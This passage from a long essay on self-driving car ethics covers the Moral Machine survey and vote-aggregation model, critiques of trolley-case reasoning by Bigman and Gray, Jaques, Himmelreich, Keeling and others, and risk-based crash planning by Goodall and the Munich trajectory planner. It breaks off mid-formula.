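In the second step, a program estimates how much weight each user gives to each feature. If β is a user's list of weights and x is an outcome's list of features, the outcome's value to that user is β·x, the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model gives a probability that a user prefers outcome x to outcome z. This probability is Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 50% if the two outcomes have equal value and about 84% if x's value is higher by 1.

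The third step averages all 1.3 million lists of weights into one, because a car could not evaluate a million models in a split second. In the fourth, the car uses the average weights to compute the value of each available outcome and chooses the outcome with the highest value. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, given the averaged model, this outcome is a winner under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never ranks an outcome lower because it gained support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so there is no need to choose between them.

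Averaging the weights can give a different result from holding a vote. Suppose two users each prefer sparing group A by a margin of 1, and a third prefers sparing group B by a margin of 3. On average B is ahead by a third of a point, so the car spares B. But under the model, the first two would vote for A 84% of the time and the third almost never would, which gives A about 56% of the vote. People who apply a rule rigidly tend to get larger weights than people who waver, so they can have more influence on the average.

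Such conflicts were rare. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model chose the same outcome as a simulated vote 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% when there were ten. Averaging therefore loses little information from the individual models, but those models may still be wrong about the users, and the researchers had no way to check what 1.3 million people would have chosen in a new dilemma. Fourteen answers are very few for estimating 23 weights. The researchers acknowledged this and pointed to later work by Richard Kim and colleagues, who predicted users' choices more accurately by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's estimated weights also draw on everyone else's answers.

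The formula also assumes that each feature counts for the same amount in every case, an assumption Kagan criticised in contrast arguments. The model cannot represent a user who would spare a child over an adult only if the child was crossing legally. Noothigattu and colleagues chose this simple form to illustrate their approach, and said that a richer one would need new methods of learning and averaging.

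They intended the system as a last resort, for when the car has no technical means of avoiding the dilemma and the law does not determine what it should do. They also described a more ordinary use of the approach, in which some of them worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, on deciding which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many made as many as 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their answers with roughly 90% accuracy. These voters knew the work and were judging a decision that the charity really makes.

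Researchers still use the Moral Machine data to study voting. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats 137 countries as one voter each and has them judge 10,000 randomly generated dilemmas. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) screens out bots and keeps only users with 100 to 500 answers, the equivalent of at least seven full sessions. Other researchers test language models on such scenarios, as in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026).

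### Whether preferences can settle what is right

Even a perfect model of what people prefer might recommend something wrong. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that Noothigattu and colleagues described their system's decisions as "credible", which is not the same as ethical. It also notes that leaving race and ethnicity out of the Moral Machine was itself an ethical choice. If users had shown a racial preference, hardly anyone would want a car to act on it. The designers therefore needed a principle from outside the survey to decide which preferences could count.

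Noothigattu and colleagues have a partial answer. They admit that the choice of features is contentious, and they want ethical and legal principles to take priority over the vote, which would decide only what the principles leave open. One such principle could be a ban on considering race, gender or profession. They also cite a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views can cancel out individual moral mistakes. This is plausible for mistakes that differ from person to person, but averaging preserves a prejudice that most people share.

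Later researchers have tried to combine public opinion with moral theory. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes "hybrid" methods that use both ordinary people's intuitions and expert judgement. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* reanalyses the answers of 51,122 Moral Machine users who completed all 13 dilemmas. It measures support for several ethical theories by counting how often each person's choices followed each theory's principles. It ignores gender, fitness and social status because they make no difference under these theories.

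Awad and colleagues' practical argument still holds despite this objection, because a survey is a reasonable way to learn what will offend people. But a rule can be unpopular and right, and a government that adopts such a rule may have to persuade people to accept it.

### Doctors, criminals and what a car can see

The dilemmas also give the car information that no real car has. A real car cannot identify a pedestrian as a doctor or a criminal from camera images. In Tempe, Uber's software could not consistently classify Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle or a bicycle. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of how debates about automated vehicles create problematic expectations, quotes Awad and colleagues' admission that the cars in their dilemmas recognised every character with complete certainty.

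Better sensors would not entirely solve the problem. Suppose one pedestrian in a hundred is a doctor, and a program identifies 90% of doctors but mistakes 5% of other people for doctors. Among 1,000 pedestrians, it would correctly label nine doctors and mislabel about 50 other people. Only about 15% of the people it labelled as doctors would be doctors, so a car that favoured them would mostly favour people who were not.

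Awad and colleagues called their assumption technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. They also explained that they included characters such as doctors and criminals mostly to make the dilemmas less repetitive, and that these characters were not part of the nine factors. This is a fair defence of the survey, but it doesn't cover the voting system, which gives a weight to every type of character.

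The objection is weaker for some other factors, since a car may be able to count pedestrians, read a traffic light, or tell a small child from an adult most of the time. Improving its cameras would not settle the moral question of whether it should use this information.

### Who played

The Moral Machine's users were people who found the site and wanted to play, not a random sample. Most of those who gave their details were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and only 27% were women. The huge sample makes the estimate for these users extremely precise, but it does not correct for ways they may differ from everyone else.

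In reply, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population's mix of gender, age, income and education. For example, if a group is half as common among users as in the population, each of its members counts double. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the very weak preference between pedestrians and passengers. None of the six personal characteristics the team examined, including religious and political views, reversed any of the nine preferences. But reweighting cannot correct for other traits that draw people to an online game about fatal crashes.

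Stronger evidence comes from two critics of the project, Bigman and Gray, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They questioned 2,352 people in samples chosen to resemble the American and British populations. When participants had to choose between two groups, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's. The Moral Machine's mix of volunteers therefore probably did not produce its main findings, at least in these two countries.

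Smaller studies have since tested other parts of the design. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies modelled on the Moral Machine, with more than 12,000 decisions from the United States and Denmark. These studies tested influences such as the perspective from which people judge the crash. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann recorded the brain activity of 34 people watching what they took to be an AI making the decisions. The researchers replicated most of the original findings on people's choices, though a sample of 34 is weak evidence about the public.

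### A third answer

Bigman and Gray thought the format of the question caused a more serious problem than the choice of people. A user who thinks a car should ignore gender still has to save either the men or the women. They therefore gave about half of their participants a third answer, treating both groups equally. Of the participants who had to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% of those with the third answer chose equal treatment. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer for seven of the eight factors they tested, all except the number of lives.

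Awad and colleagues replied, in the same issue of *Nature*, that the wording favoured equality. The first two answers mentioned killing, whereas the third mentioned only treating lives equally. It could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated this criticism. In their second study, the third answer said the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 percentage points or more on half of the questions, so the wording mattered. But 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% social status. The main exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people obeying the law. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only matters such as the number of lives to one that also considered age,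 gender and status.

Awad and colleagues also argued that Moral Machine users could have ignored any factor they disliked. If millions had ignored age, the estimated preference for the young would have been close to zero. This is true, but a user who slightly favours children when forced to choose may still not want a car to do so. Bigman and Gray compared this with forcing people to choose between black and white pedestrians, which might reveal racial bias but would not show that people want cars to act on it.

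The best part of the reply was its unpublished data. After finishing the dilemmas, users could set a slider for each of the nine factors, where the middle position meant the factor should make no difference. Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status. But most users set the age slider to favour the young, and users clearly favoured humans, more lives and people crossing legally.

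The two sides therefore agree more than they first seem to. When given the option, most people want cars to ignore gender, fitness and social status, even though the forced choices had shown a clear preference for high status. The two sides still disagree about age, and neither set of results settles the matter. The sliders avoided loaded words, but they started at positions estimated from each user's forced choices, which may have influenced where people left them. Bigman and Gray had more representative samples, and they asked about general rules instead of single crashes. General rules are closer to what a programmer has to write, since an algorithm is a policy, as Abby Everett Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019).

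### Taking the crash as given

A third answer about equal treatment still starts from a car that is about to kill someone. JafariNaimi objects to that starting point in *Smart Cars/Moral Algorithms*. Supporters of driverless cars often argue that the cars will prevent many accidents but not all deaths, so algorithms must decide who dies. She rejects these "false binary trade-offs". Her article *Our Bodies in the Trolley’s Path* (2017) proposes starting from concern for everyone who dies in car accidents, including people whom existing inequalities make more vulnerable, and rethinking transport and cities accordingly.

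Georgia Tech's *Ethics in Tech* quotes her, under her later name, Nassim Parvin, on how streets became dangerous. When cars injured children in the early twentieth century, courts overwhelmingly sided with drivers and blamed the children's mothers. She connects those rulings with children no longer being able to play safely in the street. She wants people to consider public transport, pavements and green spaces, and to ask whether they want to live in a city where they could become "the target of a killing algorithm" at any moment.

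Her history is relevant to one of the Moral Machine's factors, whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Preferring to spare those who are means accepting the crossing rules as given, although those rules partly reflect earlier decisions to give cars priority. Herzberg was crossing illegally, but the nearest crosswalk was more than 300 feet away and the brick strip looked like a footpath. A car that gave jaywalkers less protection would have put her at greater risk because of how the city had designed the road.

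Awad and colleagues reply to this kind of objection in their article, arguing that people need to agree in advance on how a car should resolve such dilemmas, however rare they are. Better public transport would not remove every car, and the remaining cars need software that does something when a crash is unavoidable. But the rarity of these dilemmas still affects how much attention they deserve. A city with a limited budget and a few hours for public debate might save far more lives by discussing crosswalks than by debating whether cars should spare executives.

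Zvolenszky (2025), in *MIT's Moral Machine Experiment*, argues that the project drew attention away from how people and organisations should share responsibility for automated driving, including in cars that still need a human driver to supervise them. None of the 40 million decisions it collected was about who should have checked the brakes. But nobody can measure how much the Moral Machine contributed to this shift in attention, since nobody knows what people would have discussed without it.

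## Why a programmed choice is a policy

Moral Machine users judge one crash at a time, but a manufacturer installs the same software in every car it sells. Unlike a driver who swerves once, a programmer who tells cars to swerve decides who gets hurt in every similar crash, and pedestrians who hear about the rule may change where they walk. Abby Everett Jaques writes in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that an algorithm "isn't a person, it's a policy". She thinks designers should therefore ask what kind of world a rule would create, and who would be better or worse off in it.

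### Three rules for every car

Jaques considers a car that must hit either a baby in a pushchair or an elderly person. She argues that if every car made the tempting choice and spared the baby, elderly people would lose access to public places. In a supermarket car park, children could run around safely while cars avoided them by swerving into elderly people, who have as much right to buy groceries as anyone else.

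Another rule would be to avoid anyone in the road, even by swerving onto the pavement. The pavement would then be riskier than the road, so pedestrians would do better to walk in the road. Designers might reply that cars should make way only for people crossing legally. Jaques objects that this amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking, and that nobody deserves to die for a minor offence. She adds that in traffic as dense as Manhattan's, people who never jaywalk may never get across.

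These examples are exaggerated. A car moving at parking speed can usually stop, so it would hardly ever have to choose between a child and a pensioner. A car that refuses to swerve into a bystander to save a jaywalker can still brake for the jaywalker. How much people would change their behaviour depends on how often a rule applies, and Jaques gives no figures. But her objection to the rule about age holds even if few people die, because the elderly would bear the extra risk every time and can do nothing about their age. Someone judging a single crash, with a single victim, could easily miss this.

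Jaques borrows the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that a series of transactions can each be fair and still add up to a disaster, as happened on the fictional railway whose managers neglected the brakes. Thinking about rules also reveals more options. For example, a city can add guardrails and well-placed crosswalks with clear sightlines, so that cars rarely have to choose. For the choices that remain, Jaques suggests leaving the outcome partly to chance, because it seems unfair to decide in advance who will lose.

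### Planning for a crash

The transport researcher Noah Goodall helped start the debate about how cars should crash. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), he pointed out that automated vehicles would probably still crash occasionally, however much safer they were. Journalists and some philosophers soon compared these crashes to Switch. Nyholm and Smids argued in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that the comparison was poor.

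In one example, a car is carrying five passengers when a heavy truck veers into its lane. The car can avoid a fatal collision only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian. This brief description makes the case look like Switch. But the car cannot determine how heavy the truck's load is, whether the driver will steer back or brake at the last moment, or exactly how slippery the road is. The pedestrian might also step out of the way. Many people who would refuse to kill him for certain might accept a 1% risk of killing him to save five others. Trolley cases never require anyone to say how large a risk is acceptable.

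The bystander at the switch acts alone, at once, and on a few facts, whereas engineers, lawyers, safety experts and members of the public can decide how to program a car long before any crash and consider anything relevant. Nyholm and Smids suggest in a footnote that planners and drivers may therefore need different principles. Minimising expected deaths might be a sensible aim for planners but an unreasonable standard for judging a driver who had half a second to react. If so, planners could not decide what to do from a verdict about the driver, even a correct one.

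Nyholm and Smids also stress responsibility. Philosophy teachers usually tell students to ignore whether the bystander would go to prison, but a car manufacturer and its regulators have to settle who must prevent crashes and who will answer for the ones that happen.

Nyholm and Smids concluded that the trolley literature was not a particularly good place to look for help. Sven Nyholm was more tolerant in his later *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), which recommends combining several methods. He argues there that comparing trolley cases with real crashes is at least indirectly useful, because listing the differences reveals what matters about the crashes. This is true, but it is a weak defence, since a careful comparison with almost any other emergency might do the same.

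### Everyday driving

In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) doubts that cars will face such dilemmas. A trolley case requires an unavoidable collision and a car with enough control to choose whom to hit. A car whose systems have failed completely cannot choose. A working car moving slowly can, but swerving into a wall will probably only injure its passenger, so the two options are no longer equally bad. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, the car may have no time to steer. Himmelreich is right to present this as a worry rather than a proof, because a car could lose its brakes and still be able to steer.

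He thinks ordinary situations deserve more attention, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view of the pavement. Human drivers judge by feel how much to slow down, but a programmer has to specify the amount or choose the data from which the software will learn it. That decision then applies to every car running the software, at every such crosswalk.

Suppose a million cars each pass 20 crosswalks a day, which makes 7.3 billion crossings a year. A change in driving style that raises the risk of a death by one in a billion per crossing will cause about seven more deaths a year. Driving slowly enough to add two seconds to each crossing will delay travellers by a total of about 11,000 hours a day. No individual driver would notice either difference, but somebody has to decide how much delay is worth imposing to save seven lives.

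Copying human drivers would not avoid the problem, because human drivers yield less readily to some groups of people than to others. The law can make this worse. American courts base damages partly on the victim's lost income, so a manufacturer that wants to limit its costs has a reason to make cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. A dilemma about two strangers of equal standing leaves out these inequalities.

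Himmelreich also considers the choice of rules a political problem. People disagree deeply about trolley cases, and a society has to find rules its members can live with despite that.

Everyday driving may be more like a trolley case than it seems. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, call regular traffic a "continuous trolley problem", because cars constantly distribute risk among road users and cannot avoid doing so just by braking. For example, a car passing between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry makes one of them safer by moving closer to the other, so the question of whose safety counts for more arises even if nobody dies.

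### Keeling's defence

The philosopher Geoff Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019) is the most systematic defence of trolley cases in this debate. It answers four arguments that the cases are irrelevant.

He calls the simplest the Not Going to Happen Argument. The industry executive Karl Iagnemma gives a version of it in *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong*. In a trolley-like crash, a driver sees the collision coming, has exactly one other path, which is also fatal, and still has time to take it. Iagnemma considers this combination extremely unlikely and expects automated vehicles to make it even rarer.

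Keeling replies that a case can be informative even if it never happens. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, assumes that the gas's particles take up no space. This is true of no real gas, but the law still describes many of them well. In the same way, an artificial case might reveal which features of an act make it right or wrong. Keeling uses one against the claim that a car's main safety goal should be to avoid harm, which he takes to mean that only harm matters. In his case, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake and let him hit the crowd, or save the crowd by accelerating into him and killing him. If only harm mattered, the car would have to kill him. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, so something else must matter too, perhaps the difference between killing and letting die.

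This is a fair use of an invented case as a counterexample. The comparison with gases is a stronger claim, and it is open to Dowding's objection about levers, which is that nobody can calculate the error in a moral verdict.

According to what Keeling calls the Moral Difference Argument, real crashes involve considerations that trolley cases leave out, such as who caused the danger and what a manufacturer owes its passengers. Keeling replies that these considerations do not make a factor from the trolley case matter any less, because letting people die either is morally relevant or is not. But Kagan attacked this assumption, and a factor that is important in a case about a skidding motorcyclist may not be important in every case.

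Keeling has a better answer to the version of the argument that concerns risk. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road with probability p. On the standard theory of decisions under risk, the value of an action a, such as braking, is

p × u(a, if she steps out) + (1 − p) × u(a, if she does not),

where u measures how good or bad each outcome is morally. Sensors and statistics help to estimate p. Trolley cases, Keeling argues, help to determine what u should take into account, and nobody can calculate an expected value without knowing that.

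The formula works equally well if a is a rule for every car instead of a single manoeuvre. The outcomes then include everything the rule causes, such as pedestrians moving off the pavement. But u is also harder to specify, because it has to rank whole patterns of harm. For example, it has to rank ten deaths spread across the population against ten deaths among the elderly, and nothing in Switch helps with such comparisons.

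The Impossible Deliberation Argument is that engineers increasingly build software that learns from examples, and such software could not apply a philosopher's principles even if they were correct. Keeling accepts this as a decisive objection to algorithms that take a trolley-like crash as input and return the right action. But he distinguishes a way of making decisions from a standard for judging them. A utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, and still advise people to rely on gratitude and kindness instead of calculating. Similarly, philosophers can help engineers judge how a car behaves without writing instructions for it to follow.

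Keeling last argues against the Wrong Question Argument, which is based on Himmelreich's claim that the problem is political. Keeling agrees that society must be able to accept a car's rules, but denies that acceptance is enough, because people might agree on something immoral. He also notes that most people accept laws against theft and murder, which rest partly on moral arguments. Those laws are easy cases, however, since hardly anyone defends murder, while philosophers have argued about the bystander case for decades. Nyholm adds that Himmelreich meant public deliberation, not merely adding up preferences. Public deliberation leaves plenty of room for moral arguments, so Keeling and Himmelreich disagree less than they seem to.

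### Whether the verdicts can be trusted

The philosopher Peter Königs asks what would follow depending on whether our verdicts on trolley cases respond to real moral differences. If they do, philosophers may eventually find the principle behind them. That principle would probably be relevant to car crashes too, so a rule for cars that conflicted with it would be suspect, although designers would also have to weigh other considerations. Even then, Königs thinks designers could hardly ever apply a verdict from a trolley case directly to a crash, because the two differ in too many ways that might matter.

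Königs doubts that anyone will find such a principle. Decades of attempts have failed, and some verdicts look arbitrary. Most people condemn pushing the man off the footbridge, but Joshua Greene found that most accept using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. If reactions to trolleys depend on such details, reactions to very similar dilemmas about cars probably do too. Königs concludes that designers should largely ignore these reactions, including the Moral Machine's results, and rely on more general judgements, such as that people who travel by car should not shift danger onto cyclists and pedestrians.

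His advice would help more if people agreed on the general judgements. He finds it plausible, for example, that killing someone who has broken the traffic rules is more permissible than killing someone who has not. Jaques directly challenges this in her remark about jaywalking. She too reasons from general principles, so distrusting verdicts about cases does not settle their disagreement.

### Kamm on self-driving cars

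Frances Kamm, who has devised many trolley cases, warned in 2020 against misusing them in this debate. Nyholm reports her point that the cases are designed so that the people on the tracks are all equally innocent, whereas in traffic someone may have caused the danger by driving recklessly and may have to bear more of the harm. Kamm also observed that many dilemmas about cars do not address the trolley problem.

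Defenders of the comparison have found a similar distinction in the early trolley literature. Nyholm reports that Hübner and White, in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018), draw on Foot and Thomson to distinguish people who are involved in a dangerous situation from those who are not. Another driver, for instance, might count as involved, but someone sitting outside a café might not.

Kamm's point about fault is compatible with part of what Jaques says about jaywalkers. A jaywalker does not deserve to die, but may still have a weaker claim than a bystander on the pavement if the car must endanger one of them. Designers would need to apply this principle carefully, because software can rarely tell who is at fault, especially where a road's design encourages people to cross illegally, as it did in Tempe.

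Automation also makes it harder to apply the distinction between killing and letting die. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* begins with a trolley taking an injured passenger to hospital while an innocent person is trapped on the track ahead. The driver must stop, even though the passenger will then die, and the best explanation seems to be that driving on would be doing harm. The article then replaces the trolley with a self-driving car, which has no driver to do the harm. Perhaps the programmer, the company, or the passenger who ordered the trip does it.

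Foot's driver and Thomson's bystander are in different positions, so it matters whether a company whose car runs into five people has killed them or let them die. If it has killed them, Foot's reasoning about the driver suggests that the car should turn towards one person instead. If it has merely let them die, the same reasoning suggests that the car should not turn. Someone has to decide which description fits before a designer can use the distinction.

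### Trolley optimism and trolley pessimism

*Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, a paper by Basl and Behrends for the US National Academies, names two views of what designers should do with trolley cases. Trolley optimists want to reach a verdict on a trolley case and program cars to follow it in similar crashes. Trolley pessimists think this is a mistake. Neither term refers to whether philosophers will ever solve the trolley problem.

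Basl and Behrends reject some common reasons for pessimism. If trolley cases leave out risk or legal liability, a philosopher can add an 80% chance that the switch works, or describe the penalty for using it. Their own reason concerns machine learning, in which programmers supply examples of good and bad results and the software works out how to produce the good ones. They compare this to training a dog, since nobody can wire a dog's brain to respond to "sit". If programmers adjust a car's behaviour in one rare crash, they may also change how it drives the rest of the time.

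In one thought experiment, two programmers argue about how many of a self-driving car's training examples should be crashes. One wants half, because the car must do the right thing when lives are at stake. The other wants none, because those examples might make the car worse at ordinary driving and so cause more crashes.

Suppose cars that learn only from ordinary driving have 100 unavoidable crashes a year, and that half of these kill five people and half kill one, for a total of 300 deaths. Cars that also learn from crashes always hit one person instead of five, but they have 400 crashes a year and kill 400 people. Anyone who concludes from Switch that we should save the greater number ought to choose the first kind of car, even though it sometimes hits five people when it could have hit one.

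If the extra training did not make ordinary driving worse, the same principle would favour the second kind. Only engineers can find out whether it does. In either case, the programmers might have learned from Switch a principle for choosing a training method, but not what a car should do at a fork in the road.

Jaques, Himmelreich, and Nyholm and Smids mainly attacked the practice of copying verdicts on trolley cases into cars, and Keeling, Königs, and Basl and Behrends also deny that designers can simply do this. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, compares trolley cases to laboratory experiments instead of models, and points out that someone could accept diverting the trolley and still think that cars should not swerve. The remaining disagreement is about whether principles learned from single cases can help in choosing a policy.

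Jaques thinks that looking at one transaction hides what matters about a rule. But she also relies on judgements about single cases. She rejects a policy because one jaywalker does not deserve to die, which we can see without imagining thousands of crashes. Kamm goes further and lets a judgement about a single moment rule out a policy, as she did with the ambulance that would not brake for pedestrians. So a designer can use principles about single cases, but also needs to know what else the policy would cause.

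### The helmet rule

A car cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, and only one of them is wearing a helmet. Goodall used this example to criticise the strategy of always maximising safety, which would make the car hit the helmeted rider, who is more likely to survive. Patrick Lin discusses the same choice in a chapter of *Autonomes Fahren*, a 2015 collection on automated driving.

Helmets reduce deaths by 22% to 42%, according to a government report cited by Zócalo Public Square. Suppose a rider without a helmet has a 10% chance of dying when hit, and a rider with one has a 6% chance. If only expected deaths count, hitting the helmeted rider is the better single choice, because the chance of a death is four percentage points lower. Yet in a reader poll by the website Robohub, only 2% supported hitting the helmeted rider, while 20% supported hitting the sturdier car in the equivalent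 choice between two cars. Robohub suggests that the helmeted rider has the moral and legal high ground. Readers could see, without thinking about policy, that it is unfair to hit someone for taking a sensible precaution.

Lin adds an objection that does depend on policy. Riders might stop wearing helmets so that cars would not target them, and buyers might avoid makes of car known for safety. How serious this is depends on the numbers. Suppose there are 100,000 riders, half of whom wear helmets. Each year they have 1,000 ordinary crashes, and cars have to choose ten times between hitting a helmeted rider and an unhelmeted one. Cars that ignore helmets hit each kind of rider half the time.

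| | Deaths in ordinary crashes | Deaths in the ten forced choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars ignore helmets | 80.0 | 0.8 | 80.8 |
| Cars hit the helmeted rider, and nobody changes their habits | 80.0 | 0.6 | 80.6 |
| Cars hit the helmeted rider, and 1% of all riders give up helmets | 80.4 | 0.6 | 81.0 |

The rule saves one life every five years if riders don't change their behavior in response. It does more harm than good if more than one rider in 200 stops wearing a helmet because of it, since helmets are useful in every crash and the rule applies in very few.

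A rider who compared the risks would keep the helmet on. Helmets prevent about 40 deaths a year per 100,000 wearers in ordinary crashes, while being the target in forced choices causes only 1.2. The incentive to ride without a helmet, which worries Lin, is therefore tiny unless forced choices become far more common. But riders who read that cars aim at helmets may not compare the risks, and very few of them would have to stop wearing helmets to cancel the policy's benefit. A manufacturer could only guess how many would stop.

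The objection about fairness does not depend on that guess. If no rider changed their habits, cars that ignored helmets would lead to one extra death every five years, and the designers would have to decide whether treating careful riders fairly was worth that death. They would need to make the kind of judgement that Robohub's readers made about two motorcyclists and one car.

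## How automated vehicles are designed to handle unavoidable harm

Goodall's example of the two motorcyclists shows that a car that always minimises expected deaths can treat careful people unfairly. He still recommended starting from expected harm. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), he proposed that engineers treat a possible crash as they would a possible reactor meltdown. For each manoeuvre, the software would list what might go wrong, multiply the probability of each outcome by its severity, and add up the results. It would then choose the manoeuvre with the best balance of risks and benefits.

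The same method covers both a lane change on a quiet road and a crash that no manoeuvre can prevent, so the software needs no separate rule for dilemmas. The method also allows options that a trolley case rules out. If a child runs into the road at the mouth of a tunnel, the car can swerve as far as possible without hitting the wall, which could avoid a collision if the child moves far enough the other way.

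Automated vehicles would still need such calculations even with better technology. Roboticists call a situation in which every possible movement leads to a crash an "inevitable collision state" (Goodall, *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, 2014). A car needs about three seconds to stop from 100 km/h and a loaded lorry about eight, and nobody can predict what everyone nearby will do over that time. Engineers can make these states rarer but cannot eliminate them while cars share the road with people.

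Goodall illustrates the method with a Google patent. A car is waiting behind a lorry that hides the traffic lights. It could see better from the left lane, but another vehicle might hit it from behind if it moved there. The patent gives that outcome a severity of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%, for a penalty of 3. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. Including the other risks, the total penalty is 8, so the car should move only if the better view is worth more than 8.

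If the car is about to turn right, changing lanes also carries a penalty of 50 for interfering with the turn. A 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian carries the same penalty (100,000 × 0.05%), so a car with these settings would treat the two as equally bad. Goodall points out that the patent's numbers are only examples. Somebody has to choose the real settings, though, and they would still imply exchange rates like this one. Goodall thinks such settings have an advantage because investigators could read them after a crash and engineers could then change them.

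He also prefers this method to a fixed ranking. For example, software that must avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even when braking would lead to a much milder collision.

### Passing a cyclist

Suppose a car with one passenger overtakes a cyclist while a lorry drives alongside in the next lane. Giving the cyclist more room brings the car closer to the lorry. In this invented example, half of collisions with the cyclist kill the cyclist, and a tenth of collisions with the lorry kill the passenger. The table gives the results of a billion such passes.

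| Distance from cyclist | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with lorry | Cyclists killed | Passengers killed | Total killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 40 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| 1.2 m | 16 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 1.4 m | 12 | 50 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| 1.6 m | 8 | 120 | 4 | 12 | 16 |

A car that minimises deaths stays 1.2 metres from a cyclist as it passes. The passenger is safest at 1.0 metres and the cyclist at 1.6. At 1.4 metres their risks are nearly equal, but there is one more death per billion passes than at 1.2.

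A second Google patent describes an automated car that, when driving between a large lorry and a small car, moves closer to the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage. Goodall objects that over millions of miles this gives occupants of small cars slightly more crashes and lorry drivers slightly fewer, although none of them agreed to it. Similarly, automated cars that leave more room behind vehicles likely to cause severe damage could have more of their crashes with small, cheap cars, whose owners tend to be poorer.

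The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone. To compare waiting with overtaking, engineers need to weigh time against lives. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30. If waiting takes 20 seconds, it costs one person about 7 cents but avoids a risk of ten deaths per billion passes, worth about 9 cents, so the car should wait.

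With two people in the car, waiting costs about 15 cents. The risk of overtaking rises to 12 deaths per billion passes because a second passenger could die, but avoiding that risk is still worth only about 11 cents. The second passenger therefore changes the decision: the car should now overtake, which exposes the cyclist to an eight-in-a-billion risk of death.

Goodall recommends asking questions that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised for such decisions, including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it and had any say in it. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't account for who benefits. This cyclist gains nothing from being overtaken and had no say in it.

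Goodall also warns against using the $9.4 million figure when someone is almost certain to die, because paying that sum does not give anyone the right to kill a person. He suggests that the value assigned to a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. This fits the fact that people spend far more on rescuing trapped miners than on preventing the next accident, but it brings back the distinction between certain and probable deaths that Fried attacked.

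### A planner that distributes risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes working software, developed at the Technical University of Munich, that implements ideas like these. The program generates many trajectories, each specifying where the car would be at every moment over the next few seconds. It estimates the risk each trajectory imposes on each road user, selects a trajectory, and starts again a moment later.

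A road user's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. To estimate the probability, a neural network predicts where everyone nearby is going, with a margin of uncertainty around each predicted position. The harm depends largely on how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed. For road users A and B, with masses m and speeds v, whose paths meet at an angle α, the change for A is

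Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α).

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is riding at 20 km/h and weighs 90 kg including the bicycle. The collision changes the cyclist's speed by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to fit curves that estimate the probability of serious injury from this change in speed, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and people without that protection, such as cyclists. They deliberately left out age, gender and other personal characteristics.

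The planner's probabilities cover only errors in predicting where people will go. In Tempe, Uber's software also misidentified the pedestrian, a kind of error the probabilities do not include.

The planner first rejects any trajectory whose risk exceeds a maximum. If overtaking a cyclist is too dangerous, for example, the car stays behind. The planner then weighs risk against travel time and comfort among the remaining trajectories. If none remain, perhaps because a collision has become unavoidable, it compares the rejected trajectories by risk alone. The planner therefore treats an unavoidable crash much as it treats ordinary driving.

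Four principles determine how the planner compares risks:

- **Average risk.** The planner prefers trajectories with a low average risk across all road users.
- **Equality.** It penalises differences between one person's risk and another's.
- **The worst-off.** It penalises the greatest harm that could happen to anyone, however unlikely, an idea that Geisslinger and colleagues took from the philosopher John Rawls.
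- **Responsibility.** It gives less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

If J_B, J_E, J_M and J_R are the scores for these principles in order, and each w is a weight, the cost of a trajectory's risks is

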